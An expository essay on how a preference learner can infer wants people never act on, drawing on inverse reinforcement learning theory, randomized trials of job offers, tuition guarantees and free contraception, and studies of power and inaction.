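Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much two environments are enough to settle when people look ahead and choose by the Boltzmann rule. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. Cao and colleagues show that these are the values v(s), the total the person expects from each state onwards. Whatever values the learner picks, the reward

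r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Here π is the probability of each action, λ is 1/β, γ is how much the person cares about the next period compared with this one, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, each with probability T. A single environment therefore cannot separate what a person enjoys now from what they expect to get later.

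A second environment has its own T, its own behaviour and possibly its own γ, but the reward has to be the same. If two rewards both fit everything the learner has seen, the gap between them must equal

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

for every state and action, where w₁ and w₂ are the differences in value in the two environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation holds only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant. The learner also gets the scale, because it is assumed to know λ. Watching people with different degrees of patience in one environment can work as well, if the same condition holds.

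Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. The designer stacks the transition tables for each action into one matrix. For n states, this matrix must have rank 2n − 1, which is 19 for ten states. If the rank is lower, more data from the same two environments won't help.

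Rolland and colleagues also prove that sometimes no number of environments is enough. Suppose the weather affects a shopkeeper's trade but nothing she does affects the weather. A learner could add any amount to her reward for rainy days without changing its predictions of her choices, so it can never learn from those choices how much she likes rain. This does no harm if the learner only has to predict what she will do, but it matters if someone wants to know how well off she is.

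States that a person cannot reach are a bigger problem for finding unattempted wants. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an environment provides no information about rewards in states nobody can reach there, however long the learner watches. For example, comparing two villages where no bank lends to women doesn't reveal whether women in either village want loans. Their method tries each available environment in turn, then returns to whichever would add the most information. In simulation it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. An auditor who can run one more trial should likewise choose a constraint whose removal would expose a want that existing records reveal little about.

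All these results require the learner to know how people think their actions lead to outcomes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner cannot infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, because there are far more unknowns than observations. Economists usually assume that beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. It is especially strong for people who have stopped trying. If the reward is already known, the learner can infer beliefs instead. Researchers have inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that they want to win the game.

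The theorems also require the same wants in both environments, which random assignment provides on average.

### Job offers in West Bengal and Mumbai

In 2022, 28 per cent of women in India were in the labour force, compared with three quarters of men, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. Many women outside the labour force say in surveys that they would like paid work. Two large trials tested which constraints were stopping them.

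Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024), in *Bringing Work Home*, recruited women who were outside the labour force from 1,670 households in and around Kolkata. The recruiters didn't mention jobs, so the sample was not limited to women hoping for one. Sixty-nine per cent had never worked for pay, and only 36 per cent said they would have the final say over taking a job. The researchers offered most of them one of five part-time jobs at random and left the rest as a control group. Each job lasted a month, involved recording sentences on a smartphone and paid up to 4,000 rupees (about $50).

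| Job offered | Chooses her own hours | Children may be beside her | Share who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, most flexible | Yes | Yes | 48% |
| Home, fixed hours | No | Yes | 46% |
| Home, no children nearby | Yes | No | 29% |
| Home, fixed hours, no children nearby | No | No | 29% |
| Nearby office | Within opening hours | No | 15% |

A woman counted as having started if she installed the app and submitted at least one task, and stricter definitions gave similar results. Someone who offered only the office job would have seen 15 of every 100 women take it. Another 33 were willing to do the same work at the same rates under other conditions.

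Letting women choose their hours made no measurable difference to take-up, so an experimenter who reasonably guessed that housewives need flexible hours would have removed the wrong constraint. Working from home doubled take-up even when children had to stay away, and allowing children nearby added another 16 to 19 percentage points.

In Mumbai, Suhani Jalota and Lisa Ho tried to remove nearly every practical objection to working in an office. Jalota's *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities* describes the 35 women-only offices they opened, each within five minutes' walk of the participants' homes, with female supervisors and room for children. The trial included 3,200 married women without jobs. Some were offered work in one of these offices, others were offered the same work at home, and the rest were in a control group. The work was done on an app that ran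 only during office hours, even for the women at home. Of the women offered office work, 27 per cent started, compared with 56 per cent of those offered work at home.

The researchers also varied the pay at random, with a monthly maximum of $60, $150 or $300. The average household earned $250 a month, so the top rate could more than double its income. Ho says such wages raised take-up by only 8 percentage points, a figure that the slides for Jalota and Ho (2024), *What Works for Her*, give for the local office job. Jalota had reported in an earlier article that take-up did not rise with pay. By either account, moving the work into the home raised take-up far more than multiplying the pay by five. In a parallel experiment, husbands accepted jobs twice as often at the high wage and had no preference between home and office.

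These women may have valued the money even though they responded weakly to higher pay. Higher pay raises V, but it may not change a woman's chance of getting her family to agree. If she puts that chance at one in 20, an extra $240 a month adds only $12 to the expected benefit of raising the subject. One wife told the researchers that her husband would let her work outside only "over his dead body". Jalota suggests another possibility, that higher pay attracts some women and puts others off, so the effects partly cancel.

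A follow-up experiment tested whether leaving the house was itself the obstacle by offering some women the home job with a daily two-minute check-in at the office. Ho reports that the check-in cut take-up by a quarter and accounts for half the difference between home and office. Two minutes is too short for travel or childcare to explain the drop. Jalota puts the total gap in this experiment at 23 points, with 12 explained by being seen to work and having to go out, and 8 by being unable to combine the job with housework. The slides show that this analysis concentrated on 221 women, so the split is approximate.

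These trials also show why a learner should be careful about converting every constraint into money. Ho and colleagues calculate that if women in West Bengal responded to pay as women in Mumbai did, flexible work would be worth $1,050 a month to them, though their households earned only about $142 a month. The estimate is implausibly high because it uses pay to measure a constraint that pay hardly affects.

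### Learning about a constraint by running into it

About half the women in each trial turned down even the most convenient job. Some didn't want it, but others had said they did. *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) used the West Bengal data to examine how well women could predict their own decisions.

Before the first job offers, an interviewer asked each woman which of the five jobs she would accept. Of the 1,250 women then assigned a job, 42 per cent had said yes to it and started work, 15 per cent had said no, and 42 per cent had said yes but never started. A preference learner trained only on the final decisions would classify everyone in the last two groups as not wanting the job.

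After the jobs ended, the researchers asked 1,524 of the women to choose between another job offer and a pressure cooker worth 900 rupees, about $10 or 8 per cent of a month's household income. One of the choices would count, so a woman who chose a job and then didn't take it got neither. A quarter of the control group made this mistake, compared with 20 per cent of the women who had received an earlier job offer. The earlier offer seems to have taught some women what would happen if they tried to accept one.

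Ho and her co-authors think the women learned mostly about their families. The improvement was just as large for sewing and other manual jobs as for phone work, and it came from educated women with their own phones, who had the least reason to doubt they could do the tasks. Women without the final say over whether they worked improved more than women who had it, as this explanation predicts, but the difference could be due to chance.

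The experiment measured only one kind of mistake, because Ho and colleagues counted every woman who chose the pressure cooker as having predicted correctly, even if she could have taken the job and would have been glad of it. Women who are too pessimistic about their families are the ones whose wants never lead to an attempt. To find them, a researcher could also offer the job to a random sample of the women who chose the cooker and see how many started.

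### Certainty about college costs

The job trials recorded whether people started work. A trial at the University of Michigan also recorded whether people applied, so it tests more directly what leads people to try. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) studied about 4,000 high-achieving students from low-income families in the state. The university wrote to a randomly chosen half of them, promising four years of free tuition if it admitted them. The programme, called HAIL, did not require students to fill in any financial aid forms to qualify.

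The offer was hardly more generous than existing aid, since most of these students would have received grants covering their tuition if they had applied, been admitted and completed the forms. The letter guaranteed this aid in advance. Applications rose from 26 to 68 per cent, and enrolment from 12 to 27 per cent.

A learner with access only to enrolment records would have seen 15 extra students in every 100. The application records show 42 extra applicants, including many whom the university rejected or who went elsewhere. Not all 42 had necessarily wanted to attend before the letter arrived. A personal letter from a famous university may have led students to think they had a good chance of admission, or given them the idea of applying. But the expected grant barely changed, so the control group's low application rate can't have meant that most of these students would turn down a free place.

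In *The Power of Certainty* (2023), Burland, Dynarski and colleagues tested how much the certainty mattered. Some students received the unconditional promise, while others were told that tuition would be free if they proved their need through the usual forms. The conditional offer raised applications much less and had no effect on enrolment. Both were offers of free tuition for poor students, so anyone who had tested only the conditional one might have concluded that cost was not what kept them away.

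### Free contraception and "unmet need"

Demographers have for decades measured the gap between wanting to avoid pregnancy and using contraception. They count a woman as having an unmet need for contraception if she could become pregnant, says she wants no more children or wants to wait at least two years, and uses no contraceptive method. The full definition adds some women who are pregnant or have recently given birth and did not intend the pregnancy. Surveys usually apply it to married women, and sometimes to unmarried women who are sexually active.

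A woman can be counted as having an unmet need even if she doesn't want contraception or could easily get it, despite what the name suggests. Analysts infer the need by combining her answer about having children with a fact about her behaviour. The count includes a woman who would rather not have a baby this year but whose husband works abroad for ten months of it. It also includes a woman who has tried the pill, felt ill and decided that she would rather risk a pregnancy.

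Such cases are common. *Unmet Need for Contraception in Developing Countries* (Sedgh, Ashford and Hussain, 2016) examined surveys from 52 countries. Among married women with an unmet need, 26 per cent gave side effects or health risks as a reason for not using contraception, 24 per cent said they seldom or never had sex, and 23 per cent said that they or someone close to them opposed it. Few mentioned cost or difficulty getting supplies.

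In *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso and gave women in some of them free access to medical contraception for three years. Birth rates did not fall, and the sample was large enough to rule out even modest effects. Free contraception also made no significant difference to births when the researchers combined it with correcting exaggerated beliefs about how many children die young, or with addressing social norms about family size.

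One reading is that most of these women wanted the children they had. Surveys in West Africa find that people want large families, and a woman who tells an interviewer that she would like to wait two years may not mind much if a baby arrives sooner. If so, the unmet need was mainly a product of how it was defined. The result fits this reading well, because a strong and widespread wish to avoid pregnancy should have produced at least some response over three years.

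The trial may also have removed a constraint that mattered little. If a method costs a woman $2, and the side effects and arguments at home are as bad for her as losing $20, then making it free lowers the total from $22 to $20. In *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility*, Ashraf, Field and Lee (2014) found evidence that husbands can be an obstacle. They gave married women in Zambia access to contraceptives either alone or with their husbands. Women whose husbands were involved were 19 per cent less likely to seek family planning services and 27 per cent more likely to give birth. The women who got access alone later reported lower well-being, so hiding contraception from their husbands seems to have done them some harm.

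Births are also a poor measure of some of what a woman might want from contraception. She may want a method that is easier to hide or has fewer side effects than her current one, and switching would improve her life without changing how many children she has. The trial is strong evidence that the price of contraception did not keep birth rates high in these villages. It is much weaker evidence about how many women there wanted something they didn't have, because women who wanted fewer children but feared side effects would have behaved the same way as women who wanted more children.

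### When escape becomes possible and nobody tries

Even if an experimenter removes the right constraint, people may go on behaving as if it were still there. The best-known demonstration is an experiment on dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave electric shocks to two groups of eight dogs held in harnesses. Dogs in one group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the other group received shocks of the same length but could not stop them. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage.

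The researchers then put each dog in a box where it could escape shocks from the floor by jumping over a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to control the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks failed that often, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks by pressing the panel did. All 24 dogs presumably wanted the pain to stop. An observer who inferred their wants from their behavior in the box would have concluded that most of the dogs that had been unable to control the earlier shocks didn't mind the pain.

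Removing the barrier was not enough to get these dogs to move. In later work with James Geer, published in 1968, Seligman and Maier repeatedly dragged helpless dogs across the box on a leash, so that the dogs felt the shock end when they reached the other side. After enough repetitions, the dogs began to cross by themselves.

Seligman and Maier originally thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they reversed this view, using brain research, much of it in rats, to argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events and that animals instead learn that they have control. When an animal detects control, a region at the front of its brain suppresses the activity that would otherwise keep it passive.

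The revision affects how to interpret inaction. On the original account, people gave up only after learning from repeated failure, so an auditor could look for a history of failed attempts. If passivity doesn't have to be learned, a long hardship that a person never had a chance to influence could be enough to cause it, and her record might contain no attempts at all. Removing the hardship would not necessarily give her the experience of control she lacked. This is only an analogy, since waiting for a shock to end is very different from deciding whether to apply for a loan. But it is a reason for any test of whether people want something to include some proof that trying works.

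### Telling the possible explanations apart

If few people act after an experimenter removes a constraint, the others may not want the thing, may not believe that anything has changed, or may be held back by a different constraint. If many people act, they may have wanted the thing already, or the experience may have created the want. Take-up alone cannot separate these explanations, but an experimenter who plans ahead can collect evidence that does.

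| Explanation | Value of a guaranteed success, asked beforehand | Chance of success people report after the change | What raises take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No want | Low | High | Nothing, even with every known constraint removed |
| Wrong constraint removed | High | Low and accurate, or high with a large remaining cost | Removing a different constraint |
| Removal not believed | High | Low, although the true chance is high | Proof that trying works |
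| Want created by experience | Low | High | A chance to try the thing first |

Researchers should ask the questions about value and chance in private and, where possible, attach real consequences to the answers. The choice between a pressure cooker and a job is a good model, because a woman gave up something whichever she chose. Few people will fit a row of the table perfectly, and a group that doesn't respond will usually include people with different reasons, so analysts should estimate how many people fall under each explanation instead of choosing one for the whole group.

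The trial should vary several constraints at random, as the West Bengal trial did, to show whether the experimenter removed the wrong one. It should also remove some of them together. Suppose V is spread evenly from 0 to 100, trying costs 40, and the chance of success is 0.2. The attempt threshold is then 200, so nobody tries. Either halving the cost or doubling the chance of success lowers the threshold to 100, and still nobody tries. An experimenter who tested each change separately would find that neither worked and might decide that nobody was interested. Making both changes lowers the threshold to 50, and half the group tries.

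Adding a small constraint can be as informative as removing one. The two-minute check-in in Mumbai left the pay, the tasks and nearly all the working time unchanged, so the fall in take-up pointed to a particular obstacle. Similarly, a clinic that suspected women were staying away because neighbours might see them could offer the same appointment through a public or a private entrance.

Testing for disbelief requires a different comparison, in which everyone gets the same real improvement but a random half also get evidence of it, such as a written guarantee, a meeting with a neighbour who has succeeded, or help with a first attempt. If the bank has started approving half of all applications, guaranteeing approval to some shopkeepers shows what they would do if they had no doubts. The experimenter should ask how long people expect the change to last, since few will spend months preparing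 for an opportunity they think will soon disappear. The evidence can also make the thing itself look more attractive, so the experimenter should repeat the questions about value afterwards. If people rate their chances higher than before but the value the same, disbelief is the better explanation.

The timing of choices helps to show whether experience created a want. The women in West Bengal accepted or refused their first job before doing any of the work, so the 48 per cent who started the most flexible job can't have become interested by doing it. The offer itself might still have given them the idea. An experimenter can check this by asking about paid work some weeks before mentioning a job.

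The later results from West Bengal are harder to interpret. Two to three months after the first job, Ho and colleagues offered every woman a second job, again chosen at random. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than their second were about 5 percentage points more likely to start the second job than women who had received no first offer. Among women new to paid work who were offered the office job, the difference was 8 points, and 19 per cent of the control group started the job.

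Experience may have changed what these women wanted. Those with the most traditional views about women's roles became slightly less traditional after a job offer, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But women may also have come to trust this employer through the first job, or their husbands may have become less opposed to a second. Men had the final say in most households before and after, and the women's influence over decisions did not measurably increase, so Ho and colleagues infer that some husbands changed their minds.

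A further trial could separate these possibilities by having an unfamiliar employer make the second offer to a random half of the women. If the effect disappeared for them, trust would be the likely cause. If it remained, the researchers could ask husbands and wives separately whether they would accept an office job on the husband's approval alone, on the wife's alone, or only if both agreed. If a wife had always said she would take the job if the decision were hers, she had wanted it from the start, and her husband had changed his answer.

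## Evidence from freer people, substitute actions and other known values

Some constraints are too large for an experimenter to remove. Nobody can randomly reassign ownership of a valley's land, and the people who live there may not feel safe telling an interviewer what they think of the owner. A preference learner can still look at what similar people do under weaker constraints, the smaller steps a person takes, and the other things she values.

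### Comparing people who face weaker constraints

Suppose no bank lends to women in one village, but a bank does in a similar village nearby, where 30 per cent of women have applied for a loan. The simplest estimate is that 30 per cent of women in the first village would apply if they could. But suppose 60 per cent of women in the second village run shops, compared with 20 per cent in the first. If 40 per cent of the shopkeepers and 15 per cent of the other women in the second village applied, using the same rates for the first village lowers the estimate to 20 per cent.

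This adjustment deals only with measured differences, so it assumes that women who look alike in the data are equally likely to want loans in both villages. That would be false if women who hoped to start businesses had moved to the village with the bank. If the assumption holds, 20 per cent probably understates how many women in the first village want a loan, because some women in the second village want one but expect a refusal.

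Matthew Crenson made this kind of comparison in a 1971 study of air pollution, which Lukes (2005) cites in *Power* as an example of how to study inaction. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Several steel companies operated in East Chicago, while US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up for years. When campaigners did raise it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

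Lukes argues that a researcher has to support two claims in such cases: that people would otherwise have acted differently, and that an identifiable mechanism stopped them. The first is easy to support in Gary because hardly anyone wants to breathe poison. But Lukes adds the condition that cleaner air would not cost people their jobs, and residents of a town with one dominant employer had more reason to fear that it would. The comparison is good evidence that people in Gary wanted clean air, but weaker evidence that they wanted pollution controls despite the risk they saw to their jobs.

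*Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982) studies a harder case, the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee. The conference paper *Extending Gaventa* reports that a multinational company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. Gaventa asked why such glaring inequality met with so little protest. His answer, as he restated it in *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020), was that over time elites won the decisions about resources, used their position to keep threatening issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance.

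Much of this fits the attempt threshold. Repeated defeats make success seem less likely, and threats make trying riskier. The sense of acceptance is harder to interpret, because people may have stopped wanting change or may only have stopped talking about it.

To find out which, Gaventa proposed looking for variation in control. *Power and Powerlessness*, Knowt's study notes on the book, outlines the method. The researcher traces how the apparent agreement came about, then looks at what people did when the powerful lost some control, or when a new opportunity or outside help arrived. The researcher also compares equally deprived groups under different kinds of control. If people protested under those conditions, the quiet probably hid a grievance. If the researcher finds neither protest nor a mechanism that suppressed it, the quiet may reflect genuine agreement.

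The region's later history offers some evidence of hidden grievances. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, describes two large community organisations that grew from small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled. Both began with research by activists who documented unequal land ownership, and both went on to fight destructive mining and unfair taxation across their states. But this happened over some 40 years, during which most of the mining jobs disappeared and a new generation grew up, so it can't show what the valley's residents wanted when Gaventa first studied them.

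The political scientist James Scott criticised the original study for underestimating resistance that people hid from elites and researchers. Gaventa has since acknowledged that during his earlier research he missed some of the organising he later learned about. An auditor who finds no attempts in a record should therefore consider whether people had reasons to hide any they made.

### Moments when control weakens

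Lukes argues more generally for studying "abnormal times", when those in power relax or lose their grip. He takes the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that the Church lost a great many followers when the French Revolution cut it off from them. Lukes's own example is how Czechs reacted when the authorities relaxed their control in 1968. If people supported the old arrangement only because they were pressured to, they should behave differently once the pressure eases.

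Lukes also suggests watching how people in ordinary times respond to chances to escape a low position. In India, the sociologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes often rose within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of Brahmins, the priestly caste, although the caste system forbade this in theory. His finding counts against the view, common among outsiders, that everyone in the system accepts the hierarchy. Critics could reply that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. Lukes therefore puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the system, to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality.

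Lukes admits that this kind of evidence can never be conclusive. The method assumes that the change weakened the constraint without altering what people wanted, but political upheavals usually also bring new ideas, new leaders and sometimes new pressures. A person may join a crowd against the old authorities because she is afraid of what the crowd will do if she stays at home. An auditor can be more confident in a response that begins within days than in one that follows months of campaigning, because new wants usually take time to form.

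### Can anyone study what did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who studied power by recording who won actual decisions, thought that research on inaction faced insurmountable obstacles. In a 1963 passage that Lukes quotes, Polsby argues that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, so researchers must choose which ones matter. He accepted outcomes that many residents wanted but did not get, and thought his own methods could find them if residents had openly pursued them. He rejected outcomes that outsiders chose without considering what residents wanted or did, because the outsiders' opinions would bias the results.

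Raymond Wolfinger raised another difficulty. If people don't behave as a theory predicts they would when left to themselves, either someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

Like failure data, Polsby's methods would miss any want that people did not openly pursue. But his worry about observers also applies to preference learners. For example, a designer who believes everyone ought to want a bank loan can find unmet demand for loans in any village without a bank.

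Lukes replies that power may have prevented something even if a researcher cannot show that it did. That is true, but it gives no reason to think a particular want exists. He argues more convincingly that inaction can have definite consequences, which a researcher can trace by comparing places like Gary and East Chicago. If East Chicago had also waited until 1962, Crenson would have had much less reason to blame US Steel's dominance for the delay in Gary.

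A researcher can answer Wolfinger more fully by naming the want, the comparison and the result that would be evidence against the want before looking at the data. If the predicted action does not appear under weaker control, the learner should lower its estimate of the want. If no moment or place of weaker control exists, the learner cannot make the comparison and should record the want as unknown.

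People may also fail to act when nobody is stopping them. The political theorist Keith Dowding points out that a group can be powerless because its members find it hard to organise. Suppose 1,000 residents would each value cleaner air at $100. Joining a campaign costs $10 and raises the chance of success by one in 1,000. Each resident's attempt threshold is $10,000, so nobody joins, even though cleaner air would be worth $100,000 to them in total.

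Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, respond that powerful people often create or worsen these problems. In the United States, for example, weak legal protection lets companies make it hard for workers to form a union. The dispute matters less to a learner estimating wants than to someone deciding who is responsible or what to change, because the residents want clean air either way.

### Small steps and workarounds

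A person who never makes a full attempt may still take cheaper steps towards it. Return to the group with a $10 cost of applying, a one in eight chance of approval and an attempt threshold of $80. Now suppose the bank offers a $1 eligibility check. People think there is a one in four chance that the check will show they have even odds of approval, and otherwise it will show they have no chance. The check is worth buying if

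0.25 × (0.5V − 10) > 1,

which means V must be above $28. If V is spread evenly from 0 to 100, 72 people in every 100 will buy the check, whereas only 20 would have applied without it. About 18 of the 72 will get good news and apply. The other 54 never appear in the bank's file of applications, but the record of checks shows that they were interested.

Searching for information is evidence of a want only if people who don't want the thing seldom search for it. A journalist or a bank's competitor might use the eligibility check too. The record also misses people who are sure they would be refused, since they have nothing to learn from a check.

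Workarounds show what people are trying to achieve. If a shopkeeper with a broken freezer spends $2 a day on ice, keeping her stock cold must be worth at least $2 a day to her. That doesn't show that she wants a loan, because she might prefer to share her neighbour's freezer. Borrowing from a moneylender would be more direct evidence, since it shows that she is willing to go into debt. Inferring a want from a workaround assumes that the workaround serves the same purpose as the action the person never tried, and that the person has no other reason to use it.

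Hesitation can help a little, because people usually take longer to choose when two options seem about equally good. If a shopkeeper spends 20 minutes on an application form and then closes it, pV may have been close to c. If the cost was $10 and the chance of success was one in eight, V would be near $80. But the shopkeeper may have closed the form because a customer walked in, so a designer should look for repeated pauses at the same point and ask some of the people what stopped them.

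### What people do when they cannot migrate

Wider activity is harder to interpret. In *Effects of involuntary immobility on development*, Carling, Czaika and colleagues (2024) used the MIGNEX research project's survey of about 13,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in 25 places across ten countries. They expected people who wanted to migrate but couldn't to disengage from life at home.

Carling and colleagues found that 22 per cent of respondents had a resolute wish to leave. These people had thought seriously in the past year about migrating, preferred to go within five years, and said they would go if someone gave them the papers. The researchers assumed that anyone this determined who was still at home was unable to leave. They compared this group with the 32 per cent who had no wish to go, adjusting for differences such as age, education, wealth and attitudes to risk.

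| Form of inaction | Average share inactive | Difference among people with a resolute wish to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with work situation but not looking for new work | 26% | 11 points lower |
| No part in a voluntary or community group | 80% | 6 points lower |
| Would not join a protest, even for a cause they cared about | 52% | 16 points lower |
| Eligible to vote but did not | 22% | No clear difference |

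People who wanted to leave were therefore more active in three of the four areas. The protest result partly reflects intentions, because the measure includes people who said they would join a demonstration. In the paper's text, one group of would-be migrants is 68 per cent more likely to look for work, but in its appendix the difference is 11 percentage points.

Carling and colleagues think personality explains the link between wanting to migrate and taking action at home, because ambitious people are more likely to do both. They don't claim that being unable to leave made anyone more active. To test that, they would need to follow people over time and compare those who left with those who could not.

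Even a real difference between groups can be weak evidence about one person. Suppose 70 per cent of dissatisfied workers with no wish to leave are looking for new work, compared with 81 per cent of those with a resolute wish to leave. If the two groups make up 59 and 41 per cent of these workers, learning that someone is looking raises the probability that she wants to leave from 41 to only 45 per cent. Many people look for a new job because they dislike the one they have, whether or not they want to leave.

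People may even be less likely to look for a new job when they expect their wish to come true. Among dissatisfied workers, those who expected to migrate within five years were about 7 percentage points less likely to be looking for new work, after adjusting for how much they wanted to leave. They may have seen little point in changing jobs before they left.

A learner gets more evidence about what someone wants from an action that has few other uses. Suppose 20 per cent of people with a resolute wish to leave have looked up another country's visa rules, but only 1 per cent of those who want to stay have. If the learner finds that someone has looked them up, the probability that she has a resolute wish to leave rises from 41 to 93 per cent. General activity can show that a person is dissatisfied or energetic, and so worth asking, but it takes a more specific action to show what she wants.

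### Working from a person's other values

A learner that knows a person's purpose may be able to infer what else she would want to achieve it. De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes this in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* as a way to predict values that people have never had a chance to show. He is confident, for example, that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never seen the stranger avoid one, but he infers this from the stranger's likely concern for health and safety.

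The method relies on people wanting many things for their consequences. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. An inverse reinforcement learning system might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A system that represented her reasons could infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it.

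To calculate the value of an outcome o, the learner adds any value it has for its own sake, r(o), to the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. When the outcomes x are separate effects of o, de Font-Reaulx's formula simplifies to

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, and should describe what she thinks would happen if an outside intervention brought about o, not what o would be evidence of. Shopkeepers with bank loans may tend to have healthy businesses, but that doesn't mean a loan would make an unhealthy business healthy.

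Suppose a working freezer would be worth $400 more to the second shopkeeper than it would cost her. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of getting one with a bank loan and a 40 per cent chance without the loan, since her relatives might lend her the money. The loan therefore raises her chances by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 × $400, or $200. After $100 in interest, the loan is worth $100 to her. The learner has estimated V without seeing an attempt or asking her about loans. If her relatives were as reliable as the bank, the loan would not improve her chances, and she would be better off without it.

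The main assumption is that the learner has identified the person's purposes and beliefs correctly and omitted nothing important. A shopkeeper whose religion forbids paying interest may put a large negative value on the loan itself, so r(o) could outweigh everything else. Another may believe that the bank would seize her shop after one late payment. If she thinks the chance of that is 10 per cent and losing the shop would cost her $5,000, the value of the loan falls from $100 to minus $400.

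If her belief about the bank is false, the learner must decide which figure represents what she wants. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is almost harmless, and leaves it open. A designer can at least keep both figures, so that nobody mistakes what she would want with better information for what she wants now. Things a person has never considered need the same care. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as how someone would judge an outcome if she encountered it, which is a prediction about her reaction and may not match anything she hopes for now.

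### When the model supplies someone else's wants

A learner rarely has complete information about a person's purposes and beliefs, so a designer may fill the gaps with averages from other people. De Font-Reaulx accepts that population data work well for some things, such as predicting which songs a listener will like, but doubts that they will work for values that depend heavily on personal circumstances or for unprecedented outcomes.

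Averages are especially risky for people who have left few records. Suppose a model estimates demand for bank loans using data on 950 shopkeepers with bank accounts and 50 without. Seventy per cent of the first group want a loan, but only 20 per cent of the second do, because most of them belong to a savings club they prefer. If the model ignores the difference between the groups, it will give every shopkeeper a 67.5 per cent chance of wanting a loan. That is more than three times the true rate for those without accounts, so a model designed to find hidden wants would attribute wants to people who don't have them.

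A learner can assume some values more safely than others. Nearly everyone wants to avoid illness and hunger, so it can reasonably assume that a woman it knows little about does too. It has much less reason to assume that she would use a bank loan, a clinic or a job outside the home to do so, because those choices depend on her beliefs, her alternatives and the people around her.

A designer can look for wants borrowed from other people's data by recording whether each value and belief in a prediction came from the person, from people in similar circumstances or from the general population. The designer can also remove the best-recorded group from the data and run the model again. If the predictions for poor shopkeepers change sharply, they depended mostly on data from richer shopkeepers. A stricter test is to offer the item or opportunity in question to a small random sample of the people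 with few records, on terms that make it easy to accept, and compare how many take it with how many the model predicted would.

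## Combining the evidence into one estimate

A woman who never applied for a loan may tell an interviewer that she doesn't want one, and then apply when the bank makes approval more likely. To weigh these facts against each other, a preference learner has to estimate how likely each would be if she wanted the loan and if she didn't.

### One want and three records

Suppose she belongs to group B, where trying costs 10 and succeeds one time in eight. Say that she has the want if her V is above 20, which is enough to make someone try at even odds. Nobody can observe the want directly. The learner sees whether she tried, what she says when asked, and what she does after someone removes a constraint. The model has an equation for each:

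P(tries) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(pV − c)))

P(says yes) = a₁ if she has the want, a₀ if she doesn't

P(takes it up) = t₁ if she has the want, t₀ if she doesn't

If the three records are related only through the want, the learner can apply Bayes' rule to them one at a time. It starts with the odds that she has the want. For each record, it multiplies the odds by the probability of that record if she has the want, divided by its probability if she doesn't. Medical statisticians use the same model for diseases that no test detects perfectly. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes it with the disease in place of the want and test results in place of the records.

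With a sharp threshold, as in the earlier example, her inaction lowers the probability that she has the want only from 0.80 to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1.

An interviewer then asks her whether she wants a loan. Suppose people who want a loan say yes with probability 0.7, and others with probability 0.2. A yes multiplies the odds by 3.5 and raises the estimate to 0.91. A no multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 and lowers the estimate to 0.53.

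Next, the bank raises the chance of approval to one in five and makes sure she knows. The attempt threshold falls from 80 to 50. Among people who have the want but never tried to act on it, V ranges from 20 to 80, so half of them now apply and t₁ is 0.5. Suppose 5 per cent of people without the want also apply, out of curiosity or by mistake. If she had said no, applying raises the estimate to 0.92 and not applying lowers it to 0.37. If she had said yes and doesn't apply, the estimate is still 0.85, because half the people with the want don't respond to this offer. A learner that wrongly assumed the offer removed every constraint, and set t₁ at 0.95, would estimate 0.36 instead.

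### What the data settle and what the designer has to assume

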